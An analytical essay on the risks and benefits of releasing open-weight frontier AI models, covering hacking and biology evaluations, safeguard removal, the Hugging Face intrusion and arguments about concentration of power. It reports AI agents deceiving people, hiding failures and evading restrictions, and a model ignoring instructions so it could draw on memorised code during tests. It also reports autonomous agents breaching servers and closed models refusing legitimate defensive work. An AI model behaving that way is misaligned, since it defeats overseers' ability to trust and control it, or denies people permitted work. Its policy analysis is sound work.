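Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found a larger gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models. It gave GLM-5.3 13 multi-stage simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open model. But OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, although the tests were not identical.

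Irregular also found a problem that may affect other tests. It hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, memorised code contributed to the answer, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes as support for a finding already made. A model that has memorised the original program can spot what the tester changed, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorised code, it often did so anyway. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so this doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3 in comparisons, but scores for both open and closed models may overstate how well they would do on unfamiliar software.

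Anthropic and Z.ai both benefit if people believe that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. A dangerous Chinese release supports Anthropic's case for mandatory testing, while Z.ai sells the same ability to security companies. According to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, Z.ai said on 16 September that 100 security companies were using GLM models and that cybersecurity had become its first specialised field to bring in substantial revenue. CAISI's and Irregular's results are therefore useful checks, though Irregular's business is AI security and it may also gain from public concern.

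Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about Irregular's findings. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that the company had argued at the August launch that smaller security teams and open-source programmers should have tools as good as Mythos. Tom's Hardware was sceptical of Anthropic's study, noting that altered versions of open models were already common and that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take an enormous amount of computing power.

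### How well the safeguards hold

CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious hacking requests. It refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, GLM-5.2 never refused.

GLM-5.3 also refused direct malicious requests in Anthropic's tests, but Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The Japanese site ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* cautions that these rates come from different test conditions, so the 100% figure does not mean that GLM-5.3's safeguards always fail. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. However, Anthropic chose the techniques, and a broader survey by Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still get past closed models' safeguards at a high rate.

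Better training by Z.ai would not have removed the whole difference, because anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove most of its refusals. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3 for about $4,400 of computing, and the model kept most of its abilities. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only as Z.ai had released it, and says its results therefore give a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model.

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it described three layers of protection. One screens requests before they reach the model, another checks the purpose of a task while the model works, and the third is the model's training to refuse. 证券时报 reports that Z.ai said only this training would still work once it had published the weights.

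### Biology

The most dangerous biological misuse could kill far more people than an ordinary cyberattack, but there is less public evidence about open models' biological risks than about their cyber risks, and it is older. In the biological part of their August 2025 gpt-oss tests, Wallace and colleagues trained the model further on biological tasks and let it search the web.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues found minimal added risk, though they allowed for a slight increase in the biological ability available from open models. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest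 in finding little added risk.

A model that answers written questions well may still be little help to someone at a laboratory bench. Hong and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices either to use AI models or to rely on the internet without them. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks like those involved in work with viruses. The main measure was completing the whole workflow, which 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) did, compared with 6.6% of the other group (about five).

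The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent virologists in a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people finished that the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have somewhat lowered the novices' chances or more than doubled them.

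Neither study settles the question for the open models of late 2026. The trial ended months before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. Z.ai and its competitors have since released better models, and people have had longer to learn how to use them. The trial also studied novices, whereas a trained biologist might need help with only one or two difficult steps. In February 2026 Anthropic said that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

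A reassuring result from older models may not hold for newer ones, but that doesn't show that the newer ones are dangerous. AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities. CAISI did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but it did not check whether the answers were correct, and a detailed but wrong answer could waste a would-be attacker's time.

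David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Even showing danger can be difficult in biology, where the most realistic experiment would mean teaching people to make a weapon. Researchers have to use harmless substitutes and judge how far the results apply to real weapons.

### Records of actual misuse

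The best-documented harm from open models remains the child sexual abuse images that Thiel and colleagues traced to Stable Diffusion. Such clear links to a particular model are rarer for open language models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that malicious software sent to Ukrainian officials relied on Alibaba's open Qwen model. The team linked the campaign, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. This confirms that attackers used an open model in a real operation, but not that Qwen let them do damage they could not have done without it. The software accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's hosting service, so the host could still have intervened.

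Several of the most detailed accounts of AI-assisted hacking concern closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. In both cases Anthropic could examine the requests and close the accounts. These attacks happened even though the model was closed, so they cannot be counted as harm from open weights.

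Saxe, a security specialist, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that open models could make such campaigns more common. Cybercrime already has specialists who sell stolen access, handle payments and trade in attack tools. Saxe thinks that no single task limits this economy, but that a capable model running privately could help with many of its tasks at once. He offers this as a prediction, and it is plausible.

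By early December 2026, no investigator appears to have publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. That is some evidence against an immediate wave of spectacular attacks, which would have been hard to miss. It is poor evidence about ordinary fraud and smaller break-ins, because investigators may never learn which model, if any, helped the criminal. Counting published cases would also make closed models look more dangerous relative to open ones than they are, because a closed model's developer can find misuse in its own records, as Anthropic can with Claude.

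Some reports of bad behaviour by open models do not describe harm. In September, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which AI agents built on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get round restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had independently escaped its operators' control.

### From ability to harm

The tests measure ability fairly well, at least for hacking. Forecasting harm from those scores also requires estimating how many attackers will use the model, how much better they will do with it than with their existing tools, and how quickly potential victims will repair their systems.

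A model with a given ExploitBench score could lead to a small increase in successful break-ins, a large one, or none if criminals already use something as good. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 break-ins a year and 5%, or 500, succeed. If a new model helps them attempt another 5,000 on better-protected targets, where only 1% succeed, successful break-ins rise to 550. If it instead doubles their success rate on the original targets, the total rises to 1,000.

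A better experiment would give people with similar skills the same realistic task and randomly assign them an open model without refusals, a closed model with its safeguards on, or ordinary tools. Hong and colleagues ran a roughly similar comparison in biology, but with models that are now more than a year old. Investigators of actual attacks would also need to record which model the attackers used, when they can identify it. There are reasonably good measurements of what GLM-5.3 can do, but without this evidence, anyone estimating its harm has to guess how much real attackers have gained from it.

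## Does open release help defenders more than attackers?

Security staff can use a capable open model to find flaws in their own systems and to work out what an intruder did. In the July letter that Microsoft published, the companies argued that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". They added that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. If these uses prevent more harm than misuse of the model causes, releasing it makes people other than the developer safer overall.

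### The Hugging Face investigation

Advocates of open release often cite an attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system that took many thousands of actions. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, the company's staff first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

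Later accounts support this one. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's AI agents, and OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the companies made contact. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". A Hugging Face engineer told Swissinfo (*Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*) that closed models had blocked all the company's requests. The claim of partial refusal comes from the company's technical report and is probably more accurate.

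An open model therefore helped a defender when closed ones would not. But Hugging Face, which signed the July letter and depends on open models for its business, drew a fairly modest lesson. It advised companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own hardware before an attack, and said this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Commey points out that nobody gave the same log to different models under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much difference GLM-5.2 made. The attack came from internal models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards, not from an open model, and publishing those models' weights would not obviously have prevented it.

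Providers could also avoid such refusals without publishing weights. Commey suggests that they could offer an emergency mode for identified investigators, with detailed records and a later review. Another option is to give operators of critical infrastructure a private copy of a model. A private copy would let them keep the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on their own machines, which Hugging Face valued, while an emergency mode on a provider's servers might not. Either way, someone has to decide who qualifies, and a small hospital or a volunteer programmer might be excluded.

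### Who would otherwise wait longest

Commey's model, the source of the earlier formulas for private and social value, divides the people delayed by secrecy into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. Opportunists have few such options and act mainly when a tool is public and easy to use. Defenders are spread across many companies and software projects, and those with little money often cannot quickly get a substitute for a withheld model.

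If a laboratory keeps its weights private, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at some average rate, λ (lambda), per year. Commey assumes that this rate stays constant, so the chance that a group is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights ends the wait. The expected capability that release adds for a group at time t is therefore

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

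where q is the model's usefulness to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Suppose that the model is equally useful to everyone, with q equal to 1. After one year, release adds e^(−0.95), or 0.39, for sophisticated attackers and e^(−0.70), or 0.50, for defenders. Opportunists with no substitute gain nearly 1.

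With these rates, secrecy delays defenders more than the sophisticated attackers it is meant to stop. The result would reverse if attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, because release would then add 0.82 for attackers and only 0.22 for defenders. These rates may be more realistic when laboratories give defenders early access. At Commey's original rates, defenders gain more after one year only if the model is at least 78% as useful to them as it is to sophisticated attackers.

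Opportunists gain the most at either set of rates, so the overall effect depends heavily on how much damage they do. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in sophisticated attackers' hands. If opportunists cause a tenth as much harm per unit, the total harm after one year is 0.39 + 0.10 = 0.49, almost equal to the 0.50 that defenders prevent. If they cause half as much, the total rises to 0.89, well above what defenders prevent. This calculation leaves out the model's other benefits and any irreversible losses.

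Commey's rates also look slow compared with the recent progress of open models. If another developer publishes a comparable model after four months, all three groups can get it at once, and the first release matters only until then. Just before the second release, the first would add 0.73 for sophisticated attackers, 0.79 for defenders and nearly 1 for opportunists, so defenders would have only a small advantage over sophisticated attackers. Commey's formula does not include releases that reach every group at once, because it assumes that each group finds substitutes independently.

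Keeping a model's weights private may deprive defenders of a useful tool, and it does not hinder a state agency that already has an equivalent model. Secrecy is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm by others to outweigh any loss to defenders.

### Comparing four ways to release a model

Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions and recorded which policy was best for society in each. The combinations varied thirteen inputs, including how fast each side finds substitutes, how much opportunists misuse the model, and how much protection many independent defenders provide. Commey then repeated the comparison with wider ranges for every input.

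| Policy | Best in the main comparison | Best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

As Commey warns, the 43.6% is only a share of the combinations chosen for the comparison, and different choices give different shares. It is not the probability that safeguarded open release is the right policy. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of cases. The results also depend heavily on the level of opportunistic misuse. In the main comparison, controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases when such misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest.

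Some of Commey's assumptions favour openness. Commey assumes that more open policies bring larger everyday benefits, such as privacy and competition, and varied the size of these benefits but not their order. The results also depend on how well removable safeguards work. Sophisticated attackers remove them, but Commey's starting assumption is that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less effective for defenders.

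Opportunists may not need to remove the safeguards themselves, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells AI security, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it." If such copies are easy to find and run, safeguards may deter much less than 62% of this misuse. Commey's main comparison allowed for figures as low as 30%, but nobody has measured the actual figure.

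### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a model before its weights are published. It gives them a real head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Commey gives the probability of this as

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ (mu) is the rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and τ (tau) is the length of the window in years.

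Commey's illustrative value for μ, the defenders' deployment rate, is 2.5 a year, so defenders take almost five months on average to deploy. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time and a four-month window about 50%. A two-week window, the length of Z.ai's delay before publishing GLM-5.3, would succeed only 9% of the time. Even an unlimited window would succeed only 11% of the time if defenders deployed at a rate of 0.5 a year and attackers found substitutes at a rate of 4 a year.

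Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to 13 large American companies in April, is a partial test of this idea. It shows what selected defenders can do with early access, but Anthropic has not published the weights. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a social-media summary of a study that compared these companies with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not use the model. The 13 companies disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month on a base of 29. The increase was only about 40% in a comparison with 26 large firms outside China.

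These results suggest that access to a strong model helps well-staffed companies find flaws, even without public release. But Anthropic chose the participants, and the study counted only disclosed flaws, so it did not measure how many attacks the companies prevented. It is also weak evidence about small organisations, which might have no one to check the model's findings.

The vetted defenders' advantage may also be small. Mediafax reports that Vals, an AI evaluation company, had several models attack simulated company networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak completed about 81% of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model completed 73%. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. The low price helps criminals, but it also lets companies test their own defences more often, as Vals' chief executive pointed out.

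### Finding flaws and fixing them

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) makes a good case that defenders can use AI better than attackers can. Defenders are more numerous, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before anyone else sees it. He also argues that skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, so they have less to gain from AI. But much of his argument supports wide access to closed models rather than open weights. He expects attackers to avoid closed services because providers monitor them, which would give defenders an advantage. He also supports more open releases, partly because he thinks American laboratories should not abandon that market.

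Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), Mozilla reported that it had fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, and that Mythos Preview had identified 271 bugs for one version of Firefox. Mozilla already had staff and automated systems to check the reports, test repairs and send them to users. Many open-source projects that companies depend on have only a few maintainers, and AI can produce reports faster than they can review them.

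Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of fixing flaws into stages: identifying possible flaws, checking them, proving their impact where necessary, preparing repairs, and reviewing and releasing those repairs. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports at $1 each, checking each report takes $200 of an engineer's time, and 50 of the flaws turn out to be real. Repairing each real flaw and releasing the fix costs another $2,000. The total is $301,000, or $6,020 per fix. Making the model free would save only $20 per fix, whereas clearer reports that halved the checking time would save $2,000. A cheap open model is therefore much more useful to a maintainer if it also reduces the work of checking and repair.

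False security reports also take up defenders' time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that a model can write a convincing but wrong report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or even days to review it. Defenders also need reliable tools. Bengio and colleagues say in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the lack of standard quality checks makes it hard to adopt AI where failures are dangerous. An attacker can try again when a model makes a mistake, but a faulty repair could shut down a hospital's computers.

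AI does not necessarily favour attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems, and a defence counted only if the agent also kept its services running. There was no statistically significant difference between how often agents broke in and how often they defended successfully, although this does not prove that the two sides were equal. Contests also leave out slow budgeting, old equipment and overworked staff. Still, the result suggests that some of the attackers' advantage comes from how organisations work rather than from the models.

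Making software flaws easier to find also affects only some attacks. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which found that 20% of breaches began with a software flaw, 22% with stolen or misused credentials and 16% with phishing. A company that repaired every flaw immediately would still have to deal with attacks that begin in other ways.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter and supports open models, reconsidered his position after a series of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he described that month as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thought reports of overworked security teams might mean that people were doing what was needed to repair the internet. A surge in disclosed flaws can help defenders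 or attackers, depending on whether defenders fix the flaws before criminals use them.

The chief information officer of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that signed the July letter, was more pessimistic in Toyo Keizai's *弓矢で機関銃には勝てない…一瞬でデータ流出するサイバー攻撃の脅威*. He said large incidents involving AI were rising sharply, and that states and criminal groups could retrain open models as powerful attack tools. His company sells defences against such attacks, so it may benefit from alarm about them. Still, his remarks show that someone can support open models while believing they help attackers considerably.

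### Why biology is different

A software company that has a working patch can send it to millions of computers within days. Some organisations take much longer to install it, and criminals can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. But copying a patch costs almost nothing, and each computer that installs it is protected against that flaw.

Biological defence is much slower. In the July statement Anthropic published, Dario Amodei argued that sufficiently capable models might help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, and cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up the development and supply of COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. That was exceptionally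 fast for a vaccine, but the virus had already spread around the world, and companies still had to make billions of doses.

An AI model might shorten the search for a vaccine, but it could do little to speed up clinical trials, build factories or persuade people to be vaccinated. Amodei's argument is therefore plausible, though it depends on models also being able to overcome practical difficulties like those that stopped most novices in the laboratory trial.

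The strongest argument that open models help defenders is weaker in biology than in software. Thousands of programmers know their own code better than any central security team does, so giving all of them a model could add a lot of protection. But the people who develop vaccines and monitor outbreaks mostly work for identifiable laboratories, companies and health agencies, so an AI developer could give many of them vetted access without publishing the weights. This would exclude some useful researchers, especially in poorer countries, but far fewer people would be able to misuse the model. Some biological defences, such as better ventilation and stockpiles of masks, don't need an advanced model.

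### What evidence would settle it

Researchers could adapt the experiment suggested earlier to software by having teams of defenders respond to a simulated intrusion, giving some teams a closed model with approved emergency access. The researchers would measure how often each model refused, how long each team took to stop the attack, and how much damage the attacker did in that time. If the closed model with emergency access worked as well as the open one, the Hugging Face case would be a much weaker reason to publish weights.

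Researchers would also need to follow what happens after a real release. They could track how quickly organisations of different sizes fix newly discovered flaws, and how often criminals exploit those flaws first. To estimate the release's own effect, they could compare software projects that adopt the model with similar projects that don't. More fixes and fewer successful attacks, including at small organisations, would be good evidence for the advocates. More disclosures without faster fixes would support the critics.

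The same approach cannot work for the worst biological attacks, because it would mean waiting for a pandemic to learn whether attackers or defenders gained more. Besides laboratory trials with harmless substitutes, health agencies could run exercises to measure how much time a model saves in detecting an outbreak, developing a treatment and delivering it. Open release would favour defenders in biology only if the model sped up the slow steps of manufacturing and distribution, or helped attackers so little with weapons that delays in those steps did not matter.

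## What would the public lose if frontier weights stayed closed?

If developers kept every frontier model closed, anyone who wanted the best AI would have to get it from a few companies. Those companies could raise prices, record what customers type, decide which uses to allow and end the service, and a government could order them to do any of this. In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Brooks called this "digital feudalism". The signatories of the July 2026 letter, many of whom sell products that run on open models, warned that closed models create "single points of failure", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post*.

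### What a closed developer controls

An open model limits the price of a closed one, and the better the open model is, the lower that limit. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a business if the best closed model does it and $9 if an open model does it, and the open model costs $1 to run. The business gains $8 by using the open model, so it will pay at most $2 for the closed one. If the open model's work were worth only $5, the closed developer could charge up to $6. With no open model, it could charge up to $10, unless another closed developer offered something similar. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google currently compete with each other, so open models would matter more to prices if that competition weakened.

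Closed developers also see their customers' data, and some of their safety measures depend on it. Anthropic required customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and admitted that this had "real costs" with customers. Brooks calls a closed provider's promises of privacy "parchment guarantees" because customers have to take them on trust. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to rely on such promises, but one that rents access to the model from a hosting company still does.

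Anthropic also decides what Fable 5 may be used for. The model does not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, which Claude passes to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found its safeguards too broad. People who have a model's weights can adapt it without asking anyone. Brooks reports that by August 2025 they had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Those totals show how much people experiment, but not how many of the versions are useful.

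### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US order of June 2026 is the best test so far of the warning about access. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Commerce eased the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

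Officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which had been found by a partner company that CNN identified as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. Neither side explained what technical changes had ended the dispute, so outsiders cannot easily tell who was right.

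Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reports that European politicians called the shutdown a "wake-up call". According to Antena 3's Romanian report *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, British member of parliament Al Carns said that British researchers had been studying the model, and hospitals trying it out, when a foreign government switched it off. Critics also argued that the shutdown gave Chinese open-model developers time to catch up.

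The government's influence extended beyond the two models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models. That month, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved, while warning that this kind of oversight should not become permanent. The concentration argument is therefore right about one important danger. A government can cut off foreign users overnight with an order to a single company, and other companies may change their plans as a result.

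But the loss was smaller than the total value of Fable 5, because Anthropic's other models kept working. Suppose a business gained $100,000 a day from using Fable 5. Over the 19 days, it would have lost $1.9 million if it had no fallback, but only $190,000 if another model could do the work 90% as well. Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian, writing in Tech Policy Press, advises programmers to keep an open model ready for this reason. The fallback has to be good but doesn't have to be at the frontier, so the June order is a stronger argument for having capable open models than for publishing the most capable ones.

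A longer dispute that affected every American model would be much more serious. Jonas Geiping, a German AI researcher, warned in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that such a dispute could badly damage Europe's economy if businesses could no longer function without strong AI. European companies that already had a model's weights and the computers to run it could continue, but the American government could still forbid American companies to publish the next version.

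If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the order could not have taken them away from European hospitals. Criminals could have kept them too, which would have mattered if the officials had been right about the danger. Krikorian replies that a developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. This is only partly true, since Anthropic has found customers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

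### Would open weights spread power more widely?

Responding to the concentration argument in a post on X on 15 August, Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to scaling laws, the regular pattern by which models improve as developers use more resources to build them. He thought open weights were slightly better in this respect but mostly shifted power to whoever had the most chips (reported in Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

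He is largely right about building new models, because someone who downloads Kimi K3 still lacks the computers to train its successor. He is less convincing about using existing ones. When sixteen companies offered DeepSeek's V3, a customer who disliked one host's prices or rules could move to another and keep the same model. A customer of a closed model usually has to change models to leave its developer. Open weights let customers choose the model and the host separately, which limits the power of developers and hosts. This helps less if a few cloud companies own most of the computers.

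Amodei also argued that institutions such as courts can disperse power, and that good rules could restrain the leading AI companies while leaving room for open models. He supports creating a body similar to FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Anthropic would presumably be one of the companies regulated, so the body's independence from those companies would matter a great deal.

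Krikorian gives the example of tractors, which farmers owned but whose software the manufacturer controlled. He says it took years of lawsuits, and action by the Federal Trade Commission in July 2026, to start loosening that control. Competition authorities could likewise stop an AI company from abusing its position, but probably not quickly.

The law is a weaker protection when the government itself cuts off access. The June order raised doubts about whether export controls can be used this way, but it ended through negotiation, and a foreign hospital had little hope of a court ruling within 19 days. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Fable 5. He proposes that it secure access through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. A contract alone might not help much if the supplier's government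 forbids delivery.

Another option is for public institutions to build and run models. Tan and colleagues want governments to pay not only for training but also for the computing and staff that make models usable. They cite GPT-SW3, which Swedish researchers trained because ChatGPT was poor at Nordic languages, and BLOOM, which was trained on a French public supercomputer. Two of the four writers are affiliated with the Public AI Network and so have an interest in the idea. They concede that public projects can be slow and that companies or officials can capture them. The best-known non-commercial models are also much less popular than commercial ones. In May 2025, people were downloading one of Meta's small Llama models about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI.

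Users of open-weight models still depend on developers to release new ones. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing weights, and he wants Europe to have several providers of its own. Brooks concedes that the cost of frontier models may leave only a few rich companies able to publish them, perhaps only for a while and under restrictive licences. Even so, access to a closed model can end in an evening, while users of an open model have much more time to adjust because their downloaded copy keeps working as it gradually becomes out of date.

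Krikorian also criticizes the focus on weights, because he thinks power is moving to the software around a model, which determines what the model can access and remember. A business whose records and routines are stored in one company's software may find it hard to leave, even if it could download an equally good model for free. Mozilla supports open software as well as open models, but his point holds regardless of that position.

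### What researchers can learn only from weights

A researcher with ordinary access to a closed model can send it questions and study the answers. With the weights, the researcher can also record and change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Suppose a certain pattern of activations appears whenever a model gives a false answer. If the model gives fewer false answers when the researcher suppresses the pattern, the pattern probably helps to cause them, which the researcher could not have learned from the answers alone.

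Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists such studies among the benefits of open release in his 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* He adds that outsiders can fine-tune an open model however they like and study versions that never refuse a request. They can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which may be impossible with a closed model if the company has changed or withdrawn it.

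Researchers usually cannot tell from the weights alone whether a model has seen the questions on a test, or which documents gave it a political bias. They also need the training data. Irregular inferred from GLM-5.3's behaviour that the model had memorised code, but with the training data Irregular could have looked for that code directly. To learn how a model would differ without certain documents, researchers also need enough computing power to retrain it. Small models with published training data, such as Pythia, are therefore useful to science despite being far from the frontier.

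It is unclear how much frontier weights add to safety research. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's large V3 and R1 models, and said researchers used models with 8 or 32 billion weights instead. Greenblatt replied that people also used a model with 70 billion weights, and that he expected them to move to somewhat larger ones. If small models are enough for most studies, developers could provide much of the research benefit without publishing their most dangerous models.

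Closed developers could also give researchers deeper access, which Greenblatt says would substantially reduce the benefits of open weights. Tan and colleagues describe an American project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that lets researchers examine the internals of open models without owning the hardware. A closed developer could offer something similar, but it could refuse access to its critics.

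### Accepting deaths to reduce a larger risk

Greenblatt thinks that open models could help kill a great many people, but he does not want people worried about AI takeover to campaign against their release. He estimates that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only closed models with good safeguards had that ability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model had this ability.

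Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies either that the increase is nearer 0.3 points or that he allowed for worse pandemics. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many people who are at least slightly competent would attempt an attack.

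At $1 million to $10 million per life, including wider economic damage, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, and on these grounds alone he would judge the release harmful.

His conclusion changes when he accounts for the risk that extremely powerful AI systems take control from humans, which he puts at roughly 30%. He expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, through a takeover or in other ways. He thinks open models reduce this danger by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

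Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If open models lowered the figure from 20% to 19.99%, they would save 800,000 lives on average, as many as Greenblatt expects misuse to kill in eight years. A benefit far too small to measure could therefore justify release. But an equally small increase would make release much worse, and Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could speed up the development of more powerful AI. His conclusion depends on whether open weights raise or lower the overall risk of a takeover, and he does not claim to have proved that they lower it.

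He describes the deaths as "a large tax in blood" and says he would not campaign for release either. He would also consider it an aggressive act for a company to publish such a model without a decision by an impartial and legitimate body. The people who might die in a pandemic would not have agreed to the trade-off, and a developer that profits from release is badly placed to accept it for them.

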